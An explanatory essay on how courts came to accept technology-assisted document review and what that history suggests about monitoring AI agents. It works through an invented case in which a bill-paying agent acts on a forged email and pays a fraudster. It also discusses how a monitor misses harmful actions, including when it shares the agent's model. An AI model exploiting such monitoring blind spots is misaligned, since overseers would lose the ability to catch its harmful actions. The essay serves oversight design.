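# What the courtroom acceptance of machine document review teaches about overseeing AI agents

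## Document review, AI agents and the terms of the comparison

Technology-assisted review (TAR), which lawyers also call predictive coding, is a way of finding the documents that one side in a lawsuit must hand over to the other. Lawyers label some of the documents, and software learns from the labels to predict which of the rest are relevant. *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a February 2012 opinion by the New York magistrate judge Andrew Peck, appears to be the first in which an American court approved the method. Judges and opposing lawyers have argued ever since about when one side has to accept a search that it did not run and cannot inspect.

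People who oversee AI agents have a similar problem. An AI agent pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. It can take far more actions in a day than anyone will read, so software has to pick out the few that a person should look at. Someone outside the company can't easily tell what the software left out. Whether the lawyers' answers apply here depends on how closely the two situations match.

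### Discovery and the other side's word

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents that the other side requests. In US federal courts, Rule 26 in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* limits discovery to unprivileged material that bears on a claim or defense in the lawsuit, and requires the effort to be proportionate to the case. Privilege mainly protects confidential exchanges between a client and a lawyer. The requesting party lists what it wants, and the producing party searches its own files and hands over the responsive documents, meaning those that fall within the request.

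Each side in a lawsuit searches its own files, because letting the opponent do it, though simpler, would expose irrelevant and privileged papers. Paula Schaefer, in *'Trust Me' Versus Transparency in Civil Document Discovery* (2019), calls this arrangement the "trust me" tradition. The requesting lawyer has to rely on the opposing lawyer to preserve the right files, search them competently, object only on proper grounds and hand over the rest. LLRX's *E-Discovery Update* (2007) described American civil litigation as "a largely self-policing activity" and expressed some amazement that it works more often than not.

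When document review fails, the requesting party may not be able to tell. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) describes a complaint by families of the Sandy Hook shooting victims, who were suing the gun-maker Remington. The families had waited years for documents, and according to their 2021 motion, the files they received included more than 18,000 random cartoons and 15,000 pictures of people go-karting, riding dirt bikes and socializing. The families could see that these files were junk, but could not work out from them which documents Remington still held.

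The rules require a "reasonable inquiry", as Guha and colleagues explain, not a perfect search. A lawyer signs to certify that the inquiry took place. Peck remarked that no lawyer with more than three million emails to search could honestly certify a production as complete, whatever the method. A requesting party that suspects a gap can question the people whose files the other side searched, or ask the judge to order more discovery. Judges mostly let the parties work out the search themselves until they disagree.

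### Four ways to search

The oldest method is to read every document. A reviewer marks each one responsive or not, and perhaps privileged. A more senior reviewer then rereads a portion and corrects the mistakes. *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2018) reports that the great majority of documents still get only one reading, so the first reviewer's decision stands. Reading everything is also expensive. The defendant in *Da Silva Moore* put the cost of review at $5 a document, and at that rate reading all three million emails would have cost $15 million.

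Keyword search narrows down the documents before people read them. The lawyers settle on a list of words, software pulls every document that contains at least one of them, and people read the results. In e-Discovery Team's *Child’s Game of “Go Fish” is a Poor Model for e-Discovery Search* (2009), Ralph Losey compared this to the card game in which children ask for cards without seeing the other player's hand, because the requesting party has to guess which words the other side's employees used. A bad guess can return too many irrelevant documents or miss relevant ones. In *Da Silva Moore*, the word "training" alone matched 165,208 emails, many of them surely irrelevant. Misses are harder to notice. Peck cites a 1985 experiment in which David Blair and M. E. Maron gave experienced searchers 40,000 documents from a case about a Bay Area rail accident and told them to find at least 75% of the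 relevant ones. The searchers thought they had done so, but on average they had found 20%.

TAR starts with a lawyer who knows the case labeling a first batch of documents, called the seed set. These may come from a random draw, keyword searches or documents the client already knows about. The software has already reduced each document's text to features, such as which words and phrases occur in it and how often. It builds a model of which combinations of features go with the lawyer's "yes" and "no" labels, then uses the model to score every other document. The lawyer labels another batch, and the software updates the model. In many systems, the software selects this batch by picking the documents it is least certain about, because those labels improve the model most.

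EDRM/Duke Law's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019), which more than 50 practitioners helped to write, describe a common way to decide when to stop training the software. The lawyer first labels a random sample of 400 to 2,000 documents, which the team keeps apart as a "control set". Training ends when the software's predictions on that sample stop improving. The team then picks a cut-off score. In an example Peck gave, the documents scoring above 50 out of 100 make up only 20% of the collection but include 97% of the relevant documents. Lawyers usually read the documents above the cut-off before handing them over. The excluded documents below it are called the null set. Nobody reads these except for a random sample, which the team draws to estimate how many responsive documents the software missed.

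Continuous active learning (CAL), the version that Grossman and Cormack developed and advocate, has no separate training phase. The software ranks the whole collection and gives lawyers the documents it rates most likely to be responsive, typically a few hundred at a time, according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021). The lawyers read and label the batch, and the software learns from the new labels and re-ranks the remaining documents. A person has therefore read every document that goes to the other side. The review ends when the lawyers decide to stop reading, not at a cut-off score.

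*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) points out that the CAL procedure does not itself specify when to stop. Some stopping rules come with a statistical guarantee, while others end the review when few new responsive documents are turning up. Grossman and Cormack recommend a simple rule, which is to stop when the non-responsive documents read so far outnumber the responsive ones by more than 1,000. Under this rule, a review that had found 5,000 responsive documents would end soon after the lawyers had read 11,000 in all.

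The newest method replaces labels with instructions. Lawyers write a prompt that explains the case and what counts as responsive, much as they would brief junior reviewers, and a language model applies it to each document. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn did this in a California lawsuit with a tool named Relativity aiR. LinkedIn first narrowed the collection with 25 search terms. The tool then made the final decision on whether each document was responsive, and people checked samples of every category. For each document, the tool gives a score, a written explanation and an argument against its own answer. If people find mistakes in the samples, the lawyers can rewrite the prompt.

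Berman and colleagues contrast this with TAR, where they say the software only ranks documents and a lawyer judges them. That is true of the documents a lawyer reads, but the software's ranking already decided the outcome for those below the cut-off. EDRM/Duke Law note that in some reviews the team also accepts the software's decisions above the cut-off.

### Counting what a search missed

Four numbers describe how well any of these searches did. EDRM/Duke Law illustrate them with a collection of a million documents. The same proportions in a collection of 1,000 look like this:

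| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the search | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Excluded (the null set) | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the search found, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that were responsive, here 80 out of 200, or 40%. Richness is the share of the whole collection that is responsive, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The elusion rate is the share of the null set that is responsive, here 20 out of 800, or 2.5%.

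This search missed a fifth of the responsive documents despite an elusion rate of only 2.5%, because the null set is so large that 2.5% of it is 20 documents. To get recall from elusion, one multiplies the elusion rate by the size of the null set, which gives the number of documents missed, and compares that with the number of responsive documents in the whole collection. Elusion alone can mislead badly when responsive documents are rare. If only 1% of a collection were responsive, a search that found nothing would have an elusion rate of 1%.

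In a real case, the team has to estimate the 20 from a random sample of the null set, so the figure carries sampling error. Whether a document is "responsive" is also a matter of judgment. Grossman and Cormack stress that two competent, careful reviewers will not pick the same documents, so a recall of 80% means 80% of what a particular reviewer would have marked.

Recall also depends on which documents are counted. Suppose a keyword search had removed 50 responsive documents before the 1,000 in the table reached the software. Recall measured on the 1,000 is still 80%, but measured on everything the producing party collected, it is 80 out of 150, or 53%. Grossman and Cormack complain that checks "all too often" cover only the later stage, but they can cover both. In a patent dispute over a neck-worn fan, which the law firm Sidley summarizes, the null set included the documents that matched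 no search term as well as those that the producing party had looked at and rejected.

### An agent that pays the bills

In an invented but ordinary case, a wholesaler puts an AI agent in charge of paying its suppliers. The company that trained the underlying model is the developer, and the wholesaler, which puts the agent to work, is the operator. Sometimes one company is both. The agent reads emailed invoices, matches them to orders, updates supplier records and sends payments.

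The wholesaler controls the agent first through its permissions, which let it read one inbox, edit supplier records and send up to $5,000 without approval. The wholesaler also keeps a log of the agent's instructions, its steps, its tool calls (the commands by which it acts on other software) and the results. A monitor reads the log and flags actions that deserve attention. The monitor can be a person, but at any substantial volume it will be software, quite possibly another language model. Finally, someone has to act on the flags, in this case an accounts manager who can hold a payment, withdraw a permission or switch the agent off.

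An email arrives that seems to come from a regular supplier and gives new bank details. The agent updates the supplier's record. Two days later it matches a genuine invoice to a genuine order and pays $4,200 into the new account, which belongs to a fraudster. Every step was within the agent's permissions. A good monitor would have flagged the change of bank details, or at least the first payment after it, and the accounts manager would have called the supplier.

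The four measures can be applied to agents by replacing "responsive document" with "harmful action". Recall becomes the share of harmful actions that the monitor flagged, precision the share of flagged actions that were harmful, richness the base rate of harmful actions, and elusion the share of unflagged actions that were harmful. The figures in the table would be different for agents. A wholesaler would quickly switch off an agent that did harm in 10% of its actions, so any agent that stays in service ought to have a far lower base rate.

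### Who stands where

| In a lawsuit | With an AI agent | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Producing party | Operator, which runs the agent and keeps the log | The developer may hold part of the record |
| Requesting party | Outside evaluator or regulator | May have no right to ask for anything |
| Written request for documents | Definition of a harmful action | The operator may write it alone |
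| Documents | Actions in the log | Harm can lie in a sequence of harmless-looking steps |
| Reviewers or TAR software | Monitor | May have only moments to decide |
| Documents that keywords removed | Actions that never reached the log | Nobody may know that they happened |
| Null set | Unflagged actions | The harm may already be done |
| Review protocol, the written terms for searching, disclosing and checking | Operator's own rules for permissions and monitoring | No opponent negotiated them |
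| Judge | Often nobody | |

The table omits the agent, which is closer to the employees whose emails fill the collection than to the TAR software. Although the agent and the software are both machines doing what people used to do, it is the monitor that sorts and excludes material, as the software does. The employees mostly wrote their emails before anyone thought of searching them, whereas an agent works while the monitor is already running.

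The parties' interests in the two settings also don't fully match. A producing party may be happy for a damaging email to stay in the null set, but the wholesaler wants its monitor to catch the fraudster because the $4,200 is its own money. If the agent were underpaying suppliers by a few dollars an invoice, the wholesaler would have less reason to look hard, and the suppliers would need to know what the monitor had missed. They could complain to the wholesaler, or sue it and request the agent's log in discovery.

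## Testing the machine against human reviewers

The obvious benchmark for TAR is a lawyer reading every document, and many lawyers assumed that such a reader would find nearly every relevant document. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) quotes a 2007 commentary in which the Sedona Conference, a legal think tank, called this belief a "myth". The Sedona Conference also conceded that nobody had settled whether software did better. The three studies Peck relied on when he approved TAR in 2012 don't all measure the same thing.

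### Searchers who thought they had finished

The oldest study is the 1985 rail-accident experiment, which found an average recall of 20%. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, made it as close to real trial preparation as they could. Two defense lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned the requests into keyword queries, and the lawyers graded the results. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found enough.

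Blair and Maron estimated what the searches had missed by drawing random samples from parts of the remaining collection that seemed likely to hold relevant documents. The lawyers graded the sampled documents without knowing that their own searches had not found them. Across the 40 requests they measured, recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. The estimates left out relevant documents outside the sampled parts, so the true average recall may have been below 20%.

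The lawyers' confidence is understandable, since on average 79% of the documents they saw were relevant, and they never saw the ones the searches missed. The computer scientist Gerard Salton objected that the searchers could have found more by using broader queries and accepting more irrelevant documents. He may have been right, but they had no reason to try because they believed they were done.

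Blair and Maron tested keyword search, and nobody in their study read the whole collection. They wanted people to read and index every document.

### Lawyers who disagreed with other lawyers

Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, worked from a full human review. The US Justice Department had demanded documents about Verizon's purchase of the phone company MCI. For Verizon, 225 lawyers spent about four months reviewing 1.6 million items, working 16 hours a day, seven days a week, at a cost of $13.6 million. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers reread a random sample of 5,000 documents without seeing the original decisions. Two e-discovery companies also ran their software over the collection.

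The new human teams agreed with the original lawyers on 76% and 72% of documents, and the two software systems agreed with them on 83% and 84%. These percentages overstate how well all four performed, because the original lawyers had marked only 9.8% of the sample responsive. A reviewer who marked every document non-responsive would have agreed with them 90% of the time. Roitblat and colleagues therefore also used measures that correct for chance agreement, and the software still did at least as well as the people.

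Overlap is a more revealing number. It is the number of documents that both reviewers marked responsive, divided by the number that at least one of them marked responsive. If one reviewer picks four documents, another picks three, and they have two in common, the overlap is two out of five, or 40%. The two new teams agreed on 70% of the sample, but their overlap was only 28%. Of the 2,067 documents that at least one team marked responsive, both teams marked 580.

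With disagreement on that scale, recall depends heavily on whose decisions count as correct. Measured against the original lawyers' decisions, the two human teams had recall of 49% and 54%, and the two software systems 46% and 53%. Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon litigator who co-wrote the study, then ruled on the 1,487 documents on which the teams disagreed. Grossman and Cormack recalculated the teams' recall using Oot's rulings and the decisions on which the teams agreed, and got 77% and 84%, although the teams' labels had not changed. They could not do the same for the software, because one of the software companies had used Oot's rulings to build its system.

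The study therefore can't show that software beats people, but Roitblat and colleagues didn't need it to for their legal argument. The rules require a reasonable inquiry, and lawyers commonly treat human review as reasonable, so a method that does as well should count as reasonable too.

### The case for doing better than people

Grossman and Cormack wanted to show that TAR could outperform human review. They used results from the 2009 Legal Track of TREC, a series of search-technology trials run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron for documents that answered mock discovery requests. For each request, law students or professional reviewers also labeled a sample of about 7,000 documents, and Grossman and Cormack used these labels to estimate how well a full human review would have performed.

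They compared the human reviewers with two teams: H5, a commercial search firm, and the University of Waterloo, where Cormack teaches.

| Request | Recall: TAR | Recall: people | Precision: TAR | Precision: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
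| Destroying or keeping documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The TAR teams had much higher precision on four of the five requests. Their lead in average recall comes entirely from two requests on which the professional reviewers did very badly, and it is not statistically significant. On the accounting-rule and football requests, the reviewers found more of the relevant documents, by about 13 and 3 percentage points, but those gaps aren't significant either.

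The TAR teams read only 1.9% of the collection on average, but Waterloo's reviewers still spent about 118 hours on four requests. A person looked at every document before Waterloo submitted it, and in one phase the reviewers took three seconds per document. The comparison was therefore between people who read documents that software had selected and people who read without that help.

Eleven teams took part in TREC that year, and Grossman and Cormack admit that they chose to analyze the two they thought most likely to beat human review. Their result shows what good TAR can do, but a lawyer buying an ordinary product couldn't assume the same performance.

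The scoring is also open to question. A senior lawyer called the topic authority had the final say on each request, but ruled only on labels that a team appealed, so every successful appeal counted against the human reviewers. Grossman and Cormack reply that the teams overlooked some of the reviewers' mistakes, which made the reviewers look better than they were. They also point out that the reviewers had more detailed written guidance. But the teams could talk to the topic authority while they worked.

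Written guidance may not have helped the reviewers much. In *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, Webber (2012) gave two high-school students documents from the request about destroying or keeping documents. They judged some using only the one-sentence request and others using the topic authority's five pages of guidelines. He scored their agreement with the topic authority on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the guidelines, one student went from 0.45 to 0.56 and the other from 0.71 to 0.64. Neither change was significant. The professional reviewers had scored 0.32, though on a different mix of documents. The study covered only one request and two students, but it weakens the idea that written guidance gave the reviewers an advantage.

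### Carelessness or honest disagreement

Some of the professionals' misses are hard to defend. One reviewer rejected an email whose writer planned to be "shredding 'till 11am", although the request covered document shredding. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 responsive documents that human reviewers had missed on two requests. They judged that 65% of the misses were plain errors, 31% were misreadings of the guidelines, and only 4% involved documents about which informed people could disagree.

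Other researchers dispute that account, according to e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012). Webber and two colleagues found that the chance of disagreement depended strongly on where search software had ranked a document, which suggests that some documents are harder to judge. The 4% figure is also based on Grossman and Cormack's own reading of the documents.

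The reason reviewers disagree matters to anyone designing a check. Better supervision can reduce carelessness, but it can't remove honest disagreement, which limits what any test can measure. Ellen Voorhees, who studied professional information analysts at an earlier TREC, put the practical upper limit at about 65% recall with 65% precision, because that was how well the analysts matched one another. The 2009 TAR teams were able to exceed that limit partly because one person settled the appeals.

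Recent search systems have become good enough that disagreement among human labelers limits what a test can measure. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) describes a study in which two new people relabeled every topic in a 2019 TREC test collection. The new labels often differed from the old ones, yet the ranking of the systems stayed much the same. But when the researchers scored the human labelers as if they were search systems, the test could not separate the best systems from the people. Beyond that point, a higher score may only mean that a system better matches one labeler's preferences.

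### The Redgrave dispute

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP reported in a working paper that Relativity aiR, the language-model tool that LinkedIn used, achieved 87.7% recall, compared with 64.4% for Relativity Assisted Learning (RAL), an older machine-learning product. Redgrave then shared its data with Cormack and Grossman (2026), who argue in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* that the comparison was unequal.

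The test used 45,004 documents from an archive of opioid-industry records. RAL ranked them, and junior contract lawyers read 34,409 in that order. The lawyers later read the rest for the study. The aiR tool labeled every document from a written prompt. A subject expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents and marked 73 responsive. The percentages imply that the RAL process flagged 120 documents in the sample, including 47 of the 73, and that aiR flagged 224, including 64 of the 73. So aiR flagged 17 more responsive documents and 87 more that the expert considered irrelevant.

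Both recall figures are rough because they rest on only 73 responsive documents. A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance in the sampling could plausibly have moved a figure. The interval is 52.3% to 75.3% for RAL and 77.9% to 94.2% for aiR. Since the two don't overlap, chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

Cormack and Grossman explain this result by who made the final decision. In what they call filtered review, software proposes documents and people decide which to hand over. In unfiltered review, the software's choice is final. Redgrave had filtered RAL's results through the contract lawyers but left aiR's unfiltered. The lawyers rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so no software could have achieved much above 65% recall after their review. When Cormack and Grossman applied the lawyers' decisions to both tools, RAL had 64% recall and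 aiR 59.5%. Without the lawyers, RAL had 97.2% and aiR 88%.

The filtered comparison is fair, and its five-point gap is well within sampling error. The unfiltered one is less convincing. RAL's 97.2% appears to count every document it sent to the contract lawyers, which was three-quarters of the collection. Fewer than one in ten of those documents would have been responsive, and Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that a court would probably find the cost of such a review disproportionate. Their better evidence against aiR is a version of CAL that learned from the contract lawyers' labels on only 2,000 documents and roughly matched aiR's results. They invented CAL, so they have a stake in the outcome, but they built their test on published open-source code, while Redgrave has kept its aiR prompts confidential.

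The case also shows how little reviewers' choices coincide. Cormack and Grossman's overlap figures, with those from the earlier studies, are:

| Who is compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Verizon's original lawyers and each later team | 16% |
| The two later Verizon teams | 28% |
| Redgrave's contract lawyers and its expert | 32% |
| aiR and the expert, counting documents aiR called marginal | 28% |
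| aiR and the expert, leaving those out | 42% |
| CAL trained on 2,000 contract lawyers' labels, and the expert | 36% |
| Professional analysts at an early TREC | 42–49% |
| One archivist judging the same records twice | 60–81% |

On its stricter setting, aiR matched the expert better than the contract lawyers did. So did the CAL software, even though those lawyers had trained it. But both results come from one lawsuit, one expert and one set of prompts. The opioid litigation was also heavily publicized, and Cormack and Grossman warn that the results may not carry over to cases that nobody has written about.

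### No higher standard for the machine

Peck drew a firmer conclusion from the early studies than they support. He wrote in *Da Silva Moore* that statistics "clearly show" computerized searches to be at least as accurate as manual review. Roitblat and colleagues had said they did not know which documents were truly relevant, and Grossman and Cormack had warned that some TAR is better than others. Still, Peck told the parties that TAR didn't need to be perfect, but had to be significantly better than the alternatives at much lower cost.

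Three years later, in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.*, Peck (2015) stated as a rule that courts should not hold TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review. He reasoned that if TAR had to pass tests not required of other methods, parties would avoid it "for fear of spending more in motion practice" than they saved on review. They would go back to keywords, and the requesting party could end up with a worse search that nobody had tested.

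Even in lawsuits, the rule has a weakness, which is that it sets no minimum. If tired contract lawyers would have found half the responsive documents, software that finds half is good enough, even where better software costs no more. Hardly anyone knows what the contract lawyers would have found, because the purpose of TAR is to avoid paying them to read everything.

### Where the rule fits an AI agent

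The wholesaler that uses an agent to pay its suppliers could apply Peck's rule to the agent by comparing it with the clerks who used to pay the invoices, and to the monitor by comparing it with a person who reads the agent's log. For the agent, the rule makes sense if the wholesaler knows how often its clerks made mistakes and was willing to accept the result.

Suppose clerks let through 12 of every 100 fraudulent requests to change a supplier's bank details, and an AI agent lets through eight. A manager who won't switch until the agent lets none through will keep the clerks and lose more money. Peck made this argument about reviewing emails, and it applies equally to invoices.

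Part of his reason doesn't apply to agents, though. Lawyers hesitated to use TAR because an opponent could challenge it in court. A wholesaler doesn't need an opponent's consent to install an agent, and the savings strongly tempt it to install one too early. A demanding standard does less harm when people are already eager to adopt the machine.

The wholesaler could measure its monitor much as Roitblat and colleagues measured software. Two accounts staff and the monitor would independently read the same stretch of log, and a senior manager would settle the disagreements. The wholesaler should look first at the overlap between the two people's judgments, since it shows how much agreement anyone could expect from the monitor. A random sample won't be enough, because if one action in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 5,000 will usually contain none. The wholesaler would have to add known examples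 of harmful actions.

Adding bad entries to a test makes human reviewers look better than they would on the job. Grossman and Cormack cite experiments in which people searching images missed far more targets when targets were rare, and they suspect that document reviewers behave the same way. Someone who reads agent logs for weeks without seeing any fraud will probably be less alert than someone in a test where every tenth entry is bad. A monitor that ties with people in the test might therefore do much better than they do on the job.

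### Where the rule breaks down

An average error rate doesn't show whether errors occur independently or together, which can greatly change the risk. If a wholesaler has 20 clerks who each miss 5% of forged invoices through unrelated lapses of attention, a fraudster who sends the same forgery 100 times will get about five payments. Twenty copies of one agent might also miss 5% of forgeries, but always the same kinds. A fraudster who hits on one of those kinds could collect all 100 payments.

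A second check has the same problem. If two clerks each miss 5% of forgeries independently, both will miss the same one only once in 400 times. A second copy of the agent may catch almost nothing that the first missed. The Verizon study suggests that using different software helps. One system found 46% of the documents that the original lawyers had marked responsive and the other found 53%, but together they found 72%. Roitblat and colleagues got about as much improvement from combining the two human teams. Both combinations also produced many more false alarms, because a document counted if either system or either team marked it. The wholesaler should therefore be suspicious of a monitor that runs on the same model as the agent, and should measure how often both fail on the same case.

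Identical errors do have the advantage of being quick to fix. Once the wholesaler discovers that the agent accepts a certain kind of forgery, it can correct every copy in an afternoon, which it can't do with 20 clerks' lapses of attention. So a shared error is tolerable if the wholesaler will notice it quickly and can undo the damage, but Peck's rule includes neither condition.

The rule also doesn't settle cases where people never did the job at the agent's speed. Courts have extended the comparison before to work people wouldn't do in full. Nobody was going to read all three million emails in *Da Silva Moore*, and the TREC reviewers labeled only samples. But those collections were fixed, so a slower reader would have faced the same number of documents. An agent's speed changes how much can go wrong. If clerks make 50 payments a day and get 1% wrong, the accounts manager has one bad payment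 to fix every two days. An agent that makes 5,000 payments a day at the same error rate produces 50 bad ones daily.

The wholesaler has to base the agent's payment limit on how many errors it can fix. If the manager can trace and recover ten bad payments a day, an agent with a 1% error rate should make no more than 1,000 payments a day, even if its error rate is lower than the clerks'.

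## Getting a court's permission to use machine review

The wholesaler can use its agent without asking anyone's permission. Lawyers who wanted to use TAR could mostly have done the same, because American judges don't normally tell a party how to search its own files. Many lawyers asked anyway, because a judge who later found the search inadequate could order an expensive repeat. *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd* (Matthews, 2016), an English judgment approving TAR, mentions one that cost about £2 million.

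In October 2011 Peck published an article saying that many lawyers seemed to be waiting for a judge to approve the method. *Da Silva Moore* came before him the next month.

### How the two sides bargained

Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its American public relations company, MSL, which they accused of underpaying women and holding back their careers. MSL had about three million emails to search. The women had very little to hand over, so MSL would get nearly all the savings from a cheaper search, while the women's case would suffer if the search missed documents.

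At the first conference, in December 2011, MSL's lawyer complained that the plaintiffs were reluctant to accept predictive coding. Peck mentioned his article and joked that MSL must have thought it had "died and went to Heaven" when he got the case. The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that they didn't oppose the method but had "multiple concerns" about MSL's plans for it. Peck told the two sides to keep talking and warned MSL that it would have to show the plaintiffs its seed set, including the documents it had marked non-responsive.

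In January, the plaintiffs' consultant, Paul Neale of the firm DOAR, told Peck that the plaintiffs had "not taken issue" with predictive coding. They objected to MSL's plan to cap the review, reading and producing only the 40,000 top-ranked emails at an estimated cost of $200,000. Peck called this a "pig in a poke". He reasoned that nobody could know where to stop until the software had ranked the emails and the lawyers had seen what was further down the ranking. If the cap would leave out many highly responsive emails, it was too low, regardless of how much money it saved.

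By February both sides had drafted protocols that used predictive coding, but they disagreed about how to train the software. The plaintiffs proposed two rounds of 16,555 documents each, and MSL proposed up to seven rounds of at least 500. MSL's lawyers would have had to label about 33,000 documents under the plaintiffs' plan, but perhaps only 3,500 under their own. Peck accepted MSL's version on the condition that he could order more rounds, "five or 500 or whatever it takes", if the software was "still doing weird things" after the seventh.

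The parties also disagreed about whose email to search. MSL offered to search the accounts of about thirty people, including its executives and most of its human resources staff. The plaintiffs wanted to add seven men whose jobs they were comparing with their own, and the chief executive, who worked in France. Peck left all eight out of the first phase. He thought the men's emails would need a different kind of search and that the plaintiffs could question the men under oath instead. French privacy law probably covered the chief executive's emails, and Peck expected any sent to the New York executives to turn up in their accounts. These rulings may have affected what the plaintiffs received as much as the training plan did, because the software could only find emails in the accounts being searched.

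### What MSL had to do

The protocol began with a random sample of 2,399 emails, which MSL's lawyers read and labeled. An estimate of richness from a sample that size should be within two percentage points of the true figure 95% of the time. The standard formula for the sample size is 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02², where 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, 0.5 is the richness that requires the largest sample, and 0.02 is the margin of error. This gives 2,401, which a small correction for a collection of three million reduces to 2,399.

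MSL's senior lawyers then added to the seed set. They ran keyword searches and labeled the top fifty results of each. They also labeled 4,000 documents that matched keywords the plaintiffs had suggested. The plaintiffs could look at all of these documents, except privileged ones, and dispute any label.

In each training round, the software would suggest new emails, MSL's lawyers would label at least 500 of them, and the plaintiffs would see the results. MSL could stop before the seventh round if the number of emails the software predicted to be relevant had changed by less than 5% and no new highly relevant ones had appeared.

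Before starting its final review, MSL had to read another random sample of 2,399 emails, this time from those the software had discarded. The plaintiffs would see this sample too and had five days to object. MSL could wait to begin the final review until the parties or the judge had settled any objections, so that it didn't risk paying for a review it would have to repeat.

Peck had refused to fix a cut-off before seeing results, but he hadn't ruled out a limit based on cost. If the last round returned more than 40,000 emails, MSL could still ask him to limit its work.

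### Peck's reasons and the plaintiffs' objections

Peck gave five reasons for approving the plan. The parties had agreed to predictive coding, there were more than three million documents, and he read the accuracy studies as showing that the method was better than the alternatives. The rules also required discovery to be cost-effective and proportionate, and MSL had proposed a transparent process.

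Peck also said that the parties' agreement made the decision "relatively easy". The plaintiffs had signed the protocol but objected to it "in its entirety", because Peck had largely rejected their own draft. Paul Weiss's *Judge Carter Adopts Magistrate Judge Peck's Order* (2012), a law firm's memo, reports that the plaintiffs later denied having agreed to predictive coding. That denial is hard to reconcile with their draft, which used predictive coding, or with a press release in which DOAR celebrated its part in the case. But a party can support a method in general and still object to a particular plan for using it. Neale told Peck that his company supported predictive coding, but that this "doesn't mean that in this case we believe it is being done right".

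Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision require judges to keep unreliable expert testimony away from juries. One of the plaintiffs' objections was that Peck should have applied the same test to predictive coding. Peck replied that the test applies to evidence at trial, and that MSL wasn't offering its emails as the result of a scientific process. Whether a jury could see a particular email would depend on the email itself, not on how MSL had found it. The test would apply if MSL wanted an expert to tell the jury about the results of the search.

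Peck's answer works for the emails that MSL would hand over. The plaintiffs were more worried about the emails it would not hand over, which no trial judge would see. The wholesaler's log raises the same difficulty. An entry showing that the agent paid $4,200 to a certain account is useful evidence however someone found it. But if the wholesaler argues that the agent did nothing else wrong because the monitor flagged nothing else, the strength of that argument depends on how reliably the monitor flags problems.

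The plaintiffs also complained that the protocol contained no agreed standard of relevance. Peck answered that their own document requests defined relevance, and that they would see MSL's labels and could bring him any disputes.

Their best objection was that nobody had said how many relevant emails would have to turn up in the final sample of discards for the review to count as a failure. They argued that leaving this open was "simply kicking the can down the road". Peck thought it was better to decide later, because the answer would depend on what the emails contained. A single "smoking gun" might mean retraining the software, while several emails that repeated known facts might not matter.

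He was right that a count alone can't tell these cases apart. But each email in the final sample would represent roughly 1,200 discarded ones. MSL had also already spent or committed about $350,000 on e-discovery, so it would have had a strong incentive to argue that a bad result was good enough. Peck could have set a minimum standard in advance and kept the power to demand more if a smoking gun turned up.

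Andrew Carter, the district judge who supervised the case, reviewed Peck's rulings under a deferential standard and upheld them in April 2012. He called the doubts about reliability premature. According to Paul Weiss, he told the plaintiffs they could come back if they found relevant documents missing.

The plaintiffs also asked Peck to step down, arguing that his article and conference talks in favor of predictive coding made him look partial. He refused. In a November 2012 order, Carter found no bias and called the parties' agreement on predictive coding "undisputed". A federal appeals court also declined to remove Peck, as K&L Gates' *Da Silva Moore* (2013) reports.

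In May 2012, Peck put MSL's email review on hold until Carter decided whether other employees could join the lawsuit, so that MSL wouldn't have to do the work twice. The approval that other judges went on to cite was therefore approval of a plan, not evidence that the plan worked.

### When the other side objects

Peck expected a case to be "slightly more difficult" if the producing party wanted to use TAR and the requesting party objected. He said he would ask the requesting party what it proposed instead.

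A Virginia judge faced that situation two months later in *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, a dispute over an aircraft hangar. The Landow companies, which had built and owned the hangar, wanted to use predictive coding and aim for 75% recall. *Opposition of Plaintiffs to the Landow Defendants' Motion for Protective Order*, filed by M.I.C. Industries, Factory Mutual Insurance, Global Aerospace and BAE Systems, argues that people should read the documents and software should only help them. The plaintiffs also objected that a 75% target, even if met, would leave out a quarter of the responsive documents.

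That objection is weaker than it sounds, since human reviewers often miss more than a quarter of the relevant documents. The plaintiffs' argument about volume was better. Landow had copied every file from every computer, including files on the owners' unrelated businesses, and then complained that there was too much to read. By its own account, only seven employees had worked on the hangar, so the plaintiffs could answer Peck's question by proposing a review of those seven people's files.

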